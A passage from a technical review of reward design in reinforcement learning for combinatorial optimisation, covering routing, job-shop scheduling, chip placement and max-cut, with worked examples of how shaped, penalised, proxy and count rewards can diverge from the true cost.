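At γ = 0.99, then, even an agent that learned perfectly would choose λ = 1 over λ = 8 here, so more exploration alone could not correct that choice.

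The last two rows suggest a second reason why shifting worked. A run ends when the solver finds the string, so adding a constant to every step changes the total reward more in longer runs. A shift of −3 increases the penalty on long runs, which restores the right order in this example. With a shift of +3, the agent gains a net 2 points for every evaluation it uses with λ = 1, so it collects more reward by taking longer. Agents trained with that shift needed 681 evaluations at size 100, more than with the original reward. Nguyen and colleagues present the harm from positive shifts as evidence of under-exploration, but the shifted reward itself also favours slow runs.

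Difficulty in learning was still part of the problem. Dividing every reward by n can't change which policy is best, yet it cut the run time at size 300 from 2,500 to 2,078. Proximal policy optimisation did poorly with the original reward even without discounting. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the discount made the return vary far more between runs, and this variation makes policy gradient training harder.

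Combining the two remedies, shifting the reward and removing discounting, did not help. At size 100, only 7% of the policies from the last quarter of training came close to the theoretical rule's run time, against 99% with the shift and γ = 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that unstable estimates of the return are the cause. Without discounting, the shift also changes the objective. With a shift of −3, the agent minimises evaluations plus three times the number of iterations, which can favour populations larger than those that minimise run time.

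The shifted agents from the 2025 study also beat the rounded theoretical rule on larger problems, at sizes 500, 1,000 and 2,000, though only by 0.3% at the largest size. A conventional tuning program found faster policies at sizes 1,000 and 2,000, but it used 75 million and 308 million steps, compared with 1.5 million for the agents.

### Penalties for broken constraints

Many problems have constraints, such as visiting every customer or keeping two parts of a chip from overlapping. Adding a penalty to the cost of each invalid solution can teach an agent to respect them. The penalty has to be large enough that breaking a constraint never lowers the total cost.

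Suppose the van may skip customers, at a penalty of 3 km for each one. The best complete tour is 19 km long. Staying in the depot incurs a penalty of only 4 × 3 = 12 km, so the agent learns not to deliver anything. Leaving out customer 2 or customer 4 shortens the best tour by 5 km, so the penalty must be above 5 km to make the complete tour the best choice. Finding this threshold requires the optimal tours, which a designer normally doesn't have, and the threshold differs between instances. A designer may therefore choose a very large penalty.

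A penalty of 1,000 km removes the incentive to skip customers, but it makes the difference between a 19 km tour and a 21 km tour hard to detect. If a half-trained agent misses one customer in 5% of its runs, the penalties alone give the return a standard deviation of about 218 km. If two such policies have tours that differ by 2 km, the training program would need roughly 95,000 runs of each for that difference to equal two standard errors. With a penalty of 10 km, it would need about ten. Molinghen and colleagues compressed their reward with a logarithm because of the same imbalance.

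A large penalty also makes the agent more cautious than the user may want. For example, one policy might always produce a valid 25 km tour, while another finds the 19 km optimum 99% of the time and misses a customer otherwise. With a penalty of 1,000 km, the second policy averages about 29 km, penalties included, so training favours the first. A user who can run the policy a few times and throw away invalid tours would be better off with the second.

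Both problems could arise with the penalties in AlphaChip, Google's agent for placing the large blocks of a computer chip. The agent's reward for a valid placement is minus an estimated cost. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward for an infeasible placement changed from −1 to −4 between two versions of the software. In the paper's tests, AlphaChip's valid placements had estimated costs between about 0.7 and 1.3. If the penalty replaces the usual reward, an agent under the old setting could score higher by failing (−1) than by completing one of the harder designs at a cost of 1.28 (−1.28).

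A reward of −4 for infeasible placements removes the incentive to fail, but the resulting drop in reward is far larger than the differences between valid placements. Across nine training runs on one design, the estimated cost averaged 0.949 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so an infeasible placement lowers the reward by about 300 standard deviations. Failing one percentage point less often raises the average reward as much as lowering the cost of valid placements by about 0.03, or three standard deviations.

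Some agents make invalid actions unavailable instead of penalising them. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, chose to test two such agents, MaskPlace and ChiPFormer, because earlier ones could place blocks on top of each other during training. Blocking invalid actions works when the solver can detect them in advance. In some problems, the solver can detect only many steps later that no valid solution is left.

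### Scheduling: a cost known only at the end

In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of operations that need particular machines in a fixed order. The usual cost is the makespan, the time when the last job finishes. When an agent builds a schedule one operation at a time, the makespan is known only once the schedule is complete, so designers look for a stand-in they can calculate after every step.

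One possible stand-in is a lower bound, a time before which the schedule can't finish. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a reward equal to the negative of any increase in this bound. The bound never falls, so the reward is never positive. The solver calculates the bound by passing the finishing times of the operations scheduled so far along each job, because an operation can't start before the previous one in its job ends. This is a simple form of constraint propagation, which means working out what each decision implies for later ones. The bound ignores possible queues for machines.

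When every operation has a place in the schedule, the bound equals the makespan. The undiscounted sum of the rewards is therefore

initial lower bound − makespan

The initial bound is fixed for each instance, so a higher return always means an earlier finish. The same telescoping argument applies to the improvement reward, which uses the cost of a complete solution instead of a bound. A loose bound doesn't affect the final sum, though it may delay the feedback.

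A small example shows how this reward differs from the alternatives. A short job needs machine 1 for two hours and then machine 2 for one hour. A long job needs machine 1 for three hours and then machine 2 for five. If the short job goes first, the long job can't start until hour 2 and finishes at hour 10. If the long job goes first, it finishes at hour 8, and the short job, which has to wait for both machines, finishes at hour 9.

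| Undiscounted return | Short job first | Long job first |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the lower bound | −2 | −1 |
| Minus the number of waiting jobs, each hour | −2 | −6 |
| Minus the makespan so far, after each operation | −20 | −25 |
| Working hours minus idle hours, to the end of the schedule | 2 | 4 |
| Actual makespan | 10 hours | 9 hours |

A reward that penalises the number of waiting jobs can lead the agent to put jobs in the wrong order for minimising the makespan. *Learning to schedule job-shop problems* (2021) uses this reward and describes the number of waiting jobs as "strongly associated" with the makespan. If all jobs are available at the start and the agent receives the reward every hour, the total waiting time is the sum of all finishing times minus a constant. The agent therefore minimises the average finishing time, often by doing short jobs first, while the makespan depends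 only on when the last job finishes.

The third row also gives the wrong order. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) discusses a reward equal to minus the makespan of the partial schedule after each action, and calls it myopic. Summing these rewards counts an early delay again at every later step, so the agent benefits from leaving long operations until last. The table assumes the order of decisions that gives each schedule its highest return. The paper describes adding shaping terms, including one based on idle time, to give the agent more guidance.

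A reward based on machine use can match the makespan exactly, depending on how the designer counts idle time. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) rewards the agent for the length of each operation it schedules and subtracts the idle time this creates on the machines. If idle time includes every unused hour on every machine until the last job finishes, it equals the number of machines times the makespan, minus the total working time. Because the total working time is fixed, the return then falls by a fixed amount for every extra hour of makespan. This no longer holds if the count for each machine stops at its last operation, because each idle hour counted lowers the return equally, but one on the busiest machine can delay the finish while one on a lightly used machine may not.

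In the same paper's training plots, the average makespan falls as the cumulative reward rises, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from reward hacking. The authors add that the penalty for a bad decision can still come several steps after it.

The lower-bound reward also works when operation durations are uncertain. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Stochastic Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problems* (2024), the solver draws many possible sets of durations, calculates the bound for each, and combines the bounds into an average or a measure of bad outcomes. The reward is the fall in this combined value. Without discounting, the return again equals a fixed starting value minus the final one, although the objective is estimated from a sample of durations.

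### Chip placement: a cost that takes hours

A modern chip contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large blocks such as memories, and sometimes millions of small standard cells. Reinforcement learning agents usually place only the macros, one at a time. Other programs then place the cells, add the wiring that distributes the clock signal, and route the remaining wires. The designer can't properly measure whether signals arrive on time or how much power the chip uses until these steps are finished.

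*PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports an average of 3.7 hours to take one placement through detailed routing. At that speed, training an agent on 100,000 placements would take about 42 years on one machine. Training on the true cost is an option when a solver can quickly turn the agent's output into a finished solution, but here the delay is too long.

The usual stand-in is half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of connected pins, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains them all, then sums the results across groups. The macro-only version ignores the pins on standard cells, so the program can compute it as soon as the agent has placed the macros. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) attributes this version's popularity to the fact that evaluating hundreds of macros takes much less computation than evaluating millions of cells.

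*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that MaskPlace divides the macro wirelength into step-by-step rewards, each equal to minus the increase caused by placing one macro. Without discounting, these rewards add up to minus the final macro wirelength, so they match this stand-in for chip quality exactly, though they may not match chip quality itself.

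Wang and colleagues tested this with ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits with everything needed to take a placement through the full design process. They compared six methods with the default placer in OpenROAD, an open-source chip design program. MaskPlace and ChiPFormer use reinforcement learning, and the others use simulated annealing, evolutionary search or gradient-based methods. In the table, the default placer scores 1, and lower is better. A timing miss is the amount by which a signal arrives too late.

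| Method | Macro wirelength | Routed wirelength | Worst timing miss | Total timing miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.014 | 0.978 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.031 | 1.355 |

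Five of the six methods had a lower macro wirelength than the default placer, but all six had a larger worst timing miss and used more power. MaskPlace had by far the highest macro wirelength of the six but the best timing. On one processor design, AutoDMP had the lowest macro wirelength and MaskPlace the highest, but AutoDMP missed its timing target by nearly three times as much as MaskPlace.

Macro wirelength is a poor stand-in for two reasons. Wang and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the length of the finished wiring, although wirelength that includes the standard cells predicted that length very well. They also found that the finished length correlated only weakly with timing. A chip's speed depends on its slowest paths, and a placer can shorten thousands of other connections without improving those. Chen and Han quote a correlation of −0.08 from ChiPBench between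 macro wirelength and the worst timing miss, which is practically none.

They also did a study of their own. For each of ten ChiPBench circuits, they ran a conventional placer with 20 different settings and compared the ranking of the placements at several stages with the final ranking by worst timing miss:

| Measurement | Average rank correlation with final timing | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|
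| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing estimate before clock wiring | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing estimate after clock wiring | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing estimate after approximate routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 |

Even a direct estimate of timing was almost useless before the clock wiring was in place. The estimate after approximate routing was much better but took about 12 minutes, which is slow for a reward that an agent needs many thousands of times. Chen and Han therefore trained a network to predict that estimate.

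AlphaChip's stand-in is broader, combining wirelength with estimates of density and congestion (too many wires competing for the same space) into a score, where lower is better. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of its placements for one design, all with low scores, and compared the scores with measurements after routing. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.40 for routed wirelength, 0.32 for power, 0.05 for the worst timing miss and 0.09 for the total timing miss. A value of 0.40 means that the placement with the lower score also has the shorter wiring in about 70% of pairs. For the worst timing miss, the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

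Those correlations might be higher if the comparison included bad placements, because a stand-in can distinguish terrible solutions from decent ones even if it can't rank the decent ones. As an agent improves, it has to choose among decent solutions, so the stand-in may be useful early in training and stop being useful later.

A placement with a lower estimated cost can turn out much worse after routing. On a processor design called BlackParrot, simulated annealing reached an estimated cost of 0.878, while a human expert's placement scored 1.263. After routing, the human placement had shorter wires, and its worst timing miss was 97 picoseconds, against 230 for simulated annealing. Simulated annealing involves no training, so the fault must lie in the objective.

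More recent work has confirmed that macro wirelength is a weak proxy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EGGPlacer*, compared six placers on 20 designs. ChipDiffusion had the lowest average macro wirelength, and their own placer's was 90% higher, but after routing their placer's wires were 15% shorter than ChipDiffusion's. They also found that the program used to place the standard cells matters. Across versions of their placer, full wirelength had a rank correlation of 0.92 with routed wirelength when measured in the design process that did the routing, but 0.66 when measured with another program.

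A near-zero correlation means that lowering the stand-in does little for timing on average, so much of the training effort is wasted. It does not show reward hacking, since it does not mean that training makes the chip worse. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiversePlace*, come closer to observing harm. They tracked the best placement found so far by an existing reinforcement learning placer, EfficientPlace, over five training runs on one circuit. As its wirelength fell, its average congestion sometimes rose. However, the congestion figure is also an estimate, and they did not route these placements. Their own placer keeps several different placements with nearly equal wirelength, so that a designer can choose among them after more accurate tests.

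Chen, Xue and colleagues provide the best evidence that the reward is responsible for poor results. They kept MaskPlace's network design but replaced its wirelength reward with scores from a model they trained on 50 layouts made with a human expert's help. On the chips those layouts came from, the new agents beat MaskPlace on routing and timing and came close to the expert.

A learned reward is still a stand-in for the cost. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of such a reward and measured how often each scored the expert's choice above several alternatives. On a processor design called Ariane, the version that agreed with the expert more often led to the worse chip, which they attribute to overfitting.

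## Why small instances make the mismatch more likely

Training is much faster on small instances. Reijnen and colleagues needed half an hour to train their agent on instances with 20 customers and ten hours on instances with 100. But a search of a small instance soon runs out of improvements, and the agent can keep receiving a count reward after that.

### A model of the count reward

Suppose a run lasts T steps and the instance allows K new best solutions. The agent finds one at each of the first K steps, for 5 points each under Kallestad's reward. It spends the rest of the run worsening the solution and repairing it, which earns an average of 2 points a step. The undiscounted return is then

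5K + 2(T − K)

With T = 1,000, the two parts compare as follows:

| New bests (K) | Points from new bests | Points from the loop | Loop's share of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,980 | 98% |
| 100 | 500 | 1,800 | 78% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 900 | 4,500 | 200 | 4% |

K depends on the starting solution and the operators as well as on size. The van's search allows at most six new bests. Kallestad starts every search from a greedily built solution, which leaves fewer improvements to find. Still, K seems to grow with size. Reijnen and colleagues' agents, which earn points only for new bests, earned more points per run on larger instances.

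The mismatch does harm when a worse searcher earns more reward than a better one. Earning a large share of the reward from looping isn't harmful in itself, because an agent that finds every improvement before it starts looping still gives the user the best solution. Suppose a thorough agent finds all K new bests, one per step, and then loops clumsily at 1.5 points a step. A hasty agent finds only half of them, also one per step, and then loops perfectly. With K = 10, the hasty agent earns 2,015 points and the thorough one 1,535. With K = 500, the thorough agent earns 3,250 and the hasty one 2,750. The hasty agent earns more whenever K is below 250, a quarter of the horizon.

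The model assumes that the agent can loop and that the solver keeps accepting worse solutions. The loop doesn't occur in a solver that accepts only improvements, like that of Molinghen and colleagues. In simulated annealing, cooling eventually stops it. If that happens halfway through the run, the loop still supplies 95% of the return at K = 10, but nothing at K = 500, because the agent is still finding new best solutions until then. Small instances also have fewer solutions of nearly equal cost, so the smallest available cost increase is relatively large and cooling blocks it sooner, which works against the model.

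With Kallestad's discount factor of 0.5, rewards more than a few steps ahead barely count, so what the agent learns depends on the situations it trains on rather than the total reward over the run. At K = 10, 990 of every 1,000 training steps come after the last possible improvement, when the agent can earn points only by looping or by leaving the solution unchanged.

### Three other possible causes

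Using the same horizon for every instance may be one cause. The loop's share depends only on the ratio K/T, so if K grows in proportion to instance size, scaling the horizon T in the same way keeps the share constant. ECO-DQN scales its horizon this way, running for two steps per vertex, while Kallestad's main runs last 1,000 steps at every size, which is 50 steps per customer with 20 customers and two with 500.

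If this is the cause, a longer run should have the same effect as a smaller instance. On pickup and delivery with 100 locations, the advantage of Kallestad's agents over random choice shrank from 6.8% after 1,000 steps to 2.4% after 25,000. But every method gets closer to the optimum in a long run, which would shrink the advantage under any reward. Contrary to the model, the count reward also did better than the cost-based one in the long runs and worse in the short ones. A long horizon alone doesn't seem to make a count reward harmful.

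Noise may also contribute. On a small instance, most policies end at or near the optimum, so their costs hardly differ, but their returns still vary by chance. Suppose the acceptance rule accepts the loop's rise in cost 80% of the time, as it does for an average rise at DRLH's starting temperature. Over 990 steps of looping, the return would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, while one more new best solution adds at most 5. It would take about 140 runs of each of two policies for a 5-point difference between them to equal two standard errors. A discount factor of 0.5 removes most of this noise because distant rewards hardly count.

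Noise alone can't produce reward hacking, though. It moves the policy in random directions, so an agent trained on the improvement reward would learn little from such instances. Hacking also requires a behaviour that reliably earns reward, such as the loop.

Tiny differences also occur on larger instances. *HeurAgenix* (2025) trains a language model to choose among heuristics and estimates the value of each choice from a limited number of simulated continuations. On a 100-city routing instance, picking any heuristic from a small set of good ones did nearly as well as always picking the best, while picking from outside the set quickly made the solution worse. The estimates were too noisy to rank the good heuristics reliably.

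*Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) trains on which of two solutions is better, so training doesn't depend on the size of the difference. The drawback is that a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, 2026) takes the size into account again for problems where the agent also chooses which customers or items to include, because sampled solutions to these problems differ a lot in value. On orienteering, its solver collected more prize value than Compass, a conventional method, at every scale from 100 to 2,000 nodes.

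The last possible cause is a bonus that shrinks as the instance grows. ECO-DQN's bonus for a new local optimum is 1/|V|, so over 2|V| steps the bonuses can total at most 2 on any graph. The record rewards are also divided by |V|, but the best cut on the random graphs that Barrett and colleagues used grows roughly as |V| to the power 1.5. The record rewards for reaching it therefore total about 0.6 with 20 vertices, 2 with 200 and 3.3 with 500. The bonuses can total about three times the record rewards with 20 vertices, but less than the record rewards with 500.

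The effect of size depends on the type of graph. On a ring, the best cut grows only in proportion to |V|, so the balance is the same at every size. A fixed horizon would make the problem much worse. With 1,000 steps on every graph, the bonuses could total 50 on a 20-vertex graph, if it had enough local optima, and 2 on a 500-vertex graph.

### Trouble on graphs with 20 vertices

Some evidence suggests that ECO-DQN's reward causes problems on the smallest graphs. *Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2023) retested ECO-DQN alongside SoftTabu, a simplified agent with nearly the same reward, giving each method 50 random starts per graph. On random graphs with 20 vertices, both agents averaged 99% of the best cut, while tabu search and plain hill climbing averaged 100%. On graphs with 40, 60 and 100 vertices, both agents averaged 100%, and hill climbing fell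 behind.

Vertices without edges may explain why a trained agent loses to hill climbing only on the easiest graphs, since they let the agent collect a second bonus for every local optimum. Random graphs with 20 vertices have 0.9 such vertices on average, while those with 40 have 0.07. Hub graphs have none, and both agents averaged 100% on hub graphs with 20 vertices. This is consistent with the agents moving between local optima to collect bonuses.

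This isn't proof, because both agents always take the flip they rate highest and so could also get stuck in a short cycle from many different starts. Training an agent without the bonus on 20-vertex graphs would help settle the question.

### DRLH's results by size

Kallestad's experiments provide the most data on a count reward at different instance sizes. The table gives the average improvement of DRLH and ALNS over random choice after 1,000 steps. A negative number means the method did worse than random choice.

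| Problem | Smallest size | DRLH | ALNS | Largest size | DRLH | ALNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 20 customers | 0.27% | 0.33% | 500 customers | 13.54% | 1.84% |
| Pickup and delivery | 20 locations | 0.04% | −0.01% | 100 locations | 7.34% | 3.50% |
| Pickup and delivery with time windows | 18 requests | 0.27% | −0.06% | 300 requests | 3.31% | 1.40% |
| Scheduling on parallel machines | 20 jobs | 2.35% | 0.81% | 500 jobs | 5.07% | 0.87% |

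In vehicle routing with 20 customers, the agent did slightly worse than the older method it was supposed to replace. Its advantage grew with size, from 2.29% at 50 customers to 6.17% at 100 and 10.62% at 200.

The model predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that easy instances leave little to gain under any reward. With 18 requests, random choice was within 0.40% of the optimum after 1,000 steps, so even a perfect agent could have gained no more than that. After 10,000 steps, DRLH and random choice both had an average gap of 0.00%, and ALNS had 0.02%. Some operators remove 20 to 40 elements at once, which presumably means rebuilding the whole solution on instances this small, so a random sequence of operators has many chances to reach the optimum.

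The scheduling results support the simpler explanation. With 20 jobs, the ratio of horizon to instance size was the same as in vehicle routing, and so was the reward, yet the agent beat random choice by 2.35%. The count reward therefore didn't stop the agent from finding better solutions when a small instance left room for them.

Good results on large instances also occur without count rewards. The 2024 thesis *Hyperheuristic Frameworks for Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the percentage improvement over the initial solution as its reward and reports consistently good performance on large problems.

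Comparing two rewards on the same instances is a fairer test because both agents have the same room to improve. In Kallestad's runs of 1,000 steps, the average gap under the count reward was about 1.6 times the gap under the cost-based reward on instances with 18 and 35 requests, and only 1.05 to 1.1 times on those with 80, 130 and 300. The count reward's disadvantage therefore shrank with size, as the model predicts. But each size had only five test instances, and in runs of 10,000 steps the disadvantage was gone at every size.

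Another hint comes from Kallestad's count of wasted uses of the deterministic operator, where the agent repeats it straight after it has failed. In pickup and delivery without time windows, the agent wasted 6.82% of its uses with 20 locations, and almost none with 50 or 100. In vehicle routing, it wasted 3.37% with 20 customers and at most 1.22% at larger sizes. The reward formula, as written, still gives a point for such a step. However, no step can improve the solution once the agent has found the optimum, so the wasted steps may not have made the result any worse.

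### Habits learned on small instances

A count reward can do only limited damage on a small instance, because nearly any varied search soon finds the optimum. The van has only 12 tours. A solver that proposed a random tour at every step would miss the best one in about 1.3% of 50-step runs and almost never in 1,000-step runs. The harm would be serious only if an agent started looping very early and kept to a few solutions.

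The greater danger is that an agent learns to loop on small instances, where looping is harmless, and then does the same on large ones. Suppose it has learned to start looping after ten new bests. On an instance that allows 500, it would miss the other 490, and its return would be 2,030 instead of 3,500. Further training on large instances would therefore discourage looping so early, but a user who applies the agent without retraining it would not get this correction.

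How much harm looping does on a large instance depends on what triggers it. DRLH's agent observes both the step number and the number of steps since the last improvement. If it has learned to loop when improvements stop, it will loop late in the search, when fewer improvements are left to find, but if it has learned to loop from step 50 onwards, it will stop searching almost at the start.

Kallestad's results can't show whether this happens, because he trained separately for each size. Reijnen and colleagues also point out that his agent observes absolute costs, which makes it hard to apply to instances unlike those it trained on. They tested transfer with their own agent, which has no loop to learn. The table gives the average prize collected, where higher is better:

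| Trained on | Tested on 20 customers | Tested on 50 | Tested on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 customers | 5.63 | 8.35 | 11.58 |
| 50 customers | 5.65 | 8.44 | 11.63 |
| 100 customers | 5.64 | 8.48 | 11.75 |

Training on larger instances was at least as good in every column, even for solving the smallest instances. On the largest instances, the agent trained on 20 customers collected 1.4% less than the agent trained on that largest size, though still more than ALNS. Training on small instances therefore gives slightly worse results even when the agent can't loop, so a similar drop under a count reward wouldn't be enough to show that the agent had learned to loop.

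Barrett and colleagues' results also suggest a cause other than the reward, which is that large graphs can look very different from the small ones used in training. On random graphs with 500 vertices, ECO-DQN reached 95% of the best cut after training on 20 vertices, 98% after training on 40 and 100% after training on 200. On hub graphs with 500 vertices, agents trained with the same reward reached about 98% whatever size they had trained on. In the random graphs, the average vertex has about three edges when there are 20 vertices and about 75 when there are 500, while in the hub graphs it has about four at every size. This difference probably explains why only the agents trained on small random graphs did worse.

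The agents trained on 20-vertex graphs also reached 100% on random graphs with 40, 60 and 100 vertices. Whatever made them miss the best cut on some 20-vertex graphs did not affect their results on the larger ones.

ECO-DQN's clearest failure on large graphs came from a change of graph type. Nath and Kuhnle took agents trained on random graphs with 200 vertices and tested them on graphs with 2,000. ECO-DQN reached 98.1% of the best known cut on random graphs, but only 86.4% on skew graphs, where connectivity is uneven, because it kept flipping the same few vertices. Training on skew graphs, still with 200 vertices, raised this to 94.5%. SoftTabu, with nearly the same reward, reached 96.5% without any training on skew graphs. Neither the reward alone nor the size of the training graphs can therefore explain the failure.

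### When large instances are harder

Some rewards are safer on small instances. If the van's agent gets a bonus for every new tour, it can collect at most 11 bonuses, because there are only 12 tours, and an agent that collects all 11 must have visited the optimum. With twenty customers, the agent can collect bonuses for the whole run without finding a good tour.

A fixed discount factor is also a bigger problem in longer runs. With ECO-DQN's discount factor of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Twenty steps are half of a run on a 20-vertex graph but only 2% of a run on a 500-vertex graph. Barrett and colleagues think this discounting probably limits the agent to exploring nearby solutions, and they suggest looking further ahead when training on larger graphs.

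Small instances can also hide a fault in the reward, as happened on OneMax. The double deep Q-network that Nguyen and colleagues trained with the original discounted reward did well at size 50 but failed from size 100 onwards. Every policy they tested during training at size 50 came close to the theoretical rule's run time, because good and poor policies barely differ in run time at that size, but none came close at sizes 200 and 300. Testing only this agent at size 50 would not have revealed the fault, although proximal policy optimisation struggled with the reward even at that size.

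## Reward designs that narrow the gap

The best-so-far reward matches what the user wants, but it can leave an agent without feedback for hundreds of steps. Most alternatives give more frequent feedback but a weaker guarantee of that match. Others keep the exact cost and change how training uses it.

### Percentage improvement on the starting solution

The 2024 thesis *Hyperheuristic Frameworks for Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Akilavan Sivakumaran, uses the percentage improvement on the initial solution as the reward, instead of DRLH's points, to leave less opportunity for reward hacking. It proposes two solvers. In DRLH+, an agent chooses the operators and simulated annealing decides which solutions to accept. In D²RLH, a second agent makes that decision.

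Sivakumaran tested the new reward and the points-based reward on the pickup and delivery problem with time windows. Compared with the points-based reward, the new one led to gradual improvements throughout the search, and the agent could adjust its strategy to longer searches. This is encouraging because Kallestad's own cost-based reward did worse than the points-based one in long runs.

How closely a percentage reward matches the cost depends on how the designer spreads it over the steps. If the reward at each step is the fall in the current cost divided by the initial cost, the undiscounted rewards add up to the total percentage improvement, and the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth between solutions. If the reward is instead the new solution's whole improvement on the initial one, the agent collects that percentage again for every step it keeps the solution. On the van's instance,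 this second design would give 88 percentage points both to the detour run and to a run that reaches the 21 km tour at the second step and stays there.

Dividing by the initial cost also puts instances of different sizes on one scale. This changes how much each instance matters, but not which run is better on a given instance. Shortening a tour by 1 km counts as a 4% improvement if the tour starts at 25 km, but only 0.4% if it starts at 250 km.

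Using a reward that adds up to the total improvement matters more in a solver like D²RLH, because an agent that controls acceptance could otherwise keep cycling through solutions to collect reward until the end of the run. With this reward, cycling would add nothing to the agent's return.

### How small a bonus has to be

A designer who wants to keep a novelty bonus can make it too small to outweigh an improvement. Suppose that every cost is a whole number, that a run lasts T steps, and that the agent can earn at most one bonus of size β per step. If the designer adds the bonus to the best-so-far reward and does not discount, the return is

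fall in the best-so-far cost + β × number of bonuses

The bonuses total at most βT. If β is below 1/T, this total is less than 1, while any improvement lowers the objective value by at least 1. Therefore, of two runs from the same start, the one that finds the better solution always has the higher return.

ECO-DQN divides its rewards by the number of vertices, so on a 20-vertex graph one extra cut edge is worth 0.05, and so is each bonus. With a 40-step horizon, the bonus would have to be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. A bonus of 0.001 reverses the order of the two agents on the ring of 20 vertices, where the direct agent finds the best cut and the touring agent only visits local optima:

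| Undiscounted return | Direct agent | Touring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.05, as in ECO-DQN | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| Bonus of 0.001, below the cap | 0.109 | 0.040 |

The guarantee applies to individual runs, but training maximises the average return over many runs. If the acceptance rule involves chance, a policy that always collects nearly a full unit of bonuses can have a higher expected return than one that gives them up for an even chance of lowering the cost by 1. Even so, the policy with the highest expected return has an expected cost less than one unit above the lowest that any policy can achieve, because the bonuses can't make up a larger difference. In ECO-DQN, flips are deterministic and any division of a 20-vertex graph can be reached in at most 20 flips, so a policy that had complete information about the run and maximised the capped return would always find the best cut.

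The drawback is a much weaker signal. The bonus is more than 40 times smaller, and if the noise in the return stays the same, detecting an effect 40 times smaller takes 1,600 times as many runs. The weaker signal matters less during stretches without new records, when bonuses are the only rewards. Even then, the network has to estimate returns to within about a thousandth to distinguish one bonus from none.

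The cap also shrinks as the horizon grows. Barrett and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the bonus on 40-vertex graphs over 80 steps, so their bonus was 80 times the cap, and it helped. They report results only for the full bonus and for no bonus, so their results don't show whether a bonus below the cap would have helped. A simpler option is to omit the bonus. ECORD did so and still beat ECO-DQN on random graphs, and *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* describes another learned solver with a similar record reward and no reward for new local optima.

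Discounting lowers the cap further. With ECO-DQN's γ = 0.95, an edge gained at step 40 counts for 0.135 of an edge, while 40 bonuses count for about 17 undiscounted ones. For the late edge to outweigh them, each bonus has to be below 1/129 of an edge instead of 1/40. With 500 vertices and 1,000 steps, the same calculation caps the bonus at about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ of an edge, which is far too small to learn from.

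Limiting how many bonuses the agent can earn allows each one to be larger. Rewarding only strict local optima halves the possible number in a 40-step run, so the bonus can be twice as large. Rewarding only the first ten new local optima would allow a bonus of almost a tenth of an edge for each, provided that the state includes the number already rewarded.

The argument also holds only if there is a smallest possible improvement. Tour lengths calculated from map coordinates can differ by tiny amounts, so the designer has to choose a threshold below which differences do not matter and use it as the unit of cost.

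### Fading a bonus out

Another option is to start with a large bonus and shrink it during training. The bonus guides the agent early on, and by the end the agent trains on the true objective alone. But the bonus is still too large for most of training. If ECO-DQN's bonus fell linearly from the value of one edge to zero, it would be below the 1/40 cap for only the last 2.5% of training on 20-vertex graphs. A safer schedule would reach zero earlier, leaving time for the agent to unlearn behaviour that the bonus reinforced.

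Fading also has a weakness, because once the bonus is gone, the agent is left with the sparse reward that made the bonus necessary. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested one method of this kind, HuRL, on simulated robots. HuRL changes the weight of a heuristic reward, which a designer adds to guide the agent, during training. Across 29 tasks, it did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the heuristic reward alone. None of these tasks was a combinatorial problem.

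### Ranking runs by quality, then length

A user may have two objectives in order of importance, such as finding the best solution and then keeping the run short. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) studies this preference in planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that achieves a set of goals, such as delivering packages to given places. The paper ranks runs by the largest number of goals satisfied at any point and breaks ties in favour of the shorter run.

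They explain why it is hard to reproduce this order with a sum of step rewards. The best value in a run is a maximum, which generally can't be split into separate contributions from each step. Discounting favours short runs, but it can also undervalue a run that reaches its best state late. A fixed penalty per step can add up until it outweighs the extra goals that a long run achieves.

These difficulties are less severe if runs have a maximum length, T. The best-so-far reward already turns the maximum over a run into a sum, as long as the state includes the best value so far. If the penalty per step is less than 1/T of the reward for one goal, the penalties in a run total less than that reward, so they only break ties, like the capped bonus. Without discounting, this gives exactly the order that Shuhailo and colleagues want.

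Their own solution, order-preserving decay, doesn't need a maximum length. The reward for the step after time t is

gain in satisfied goals + δ/(t + 2) − δ/(t + 1)

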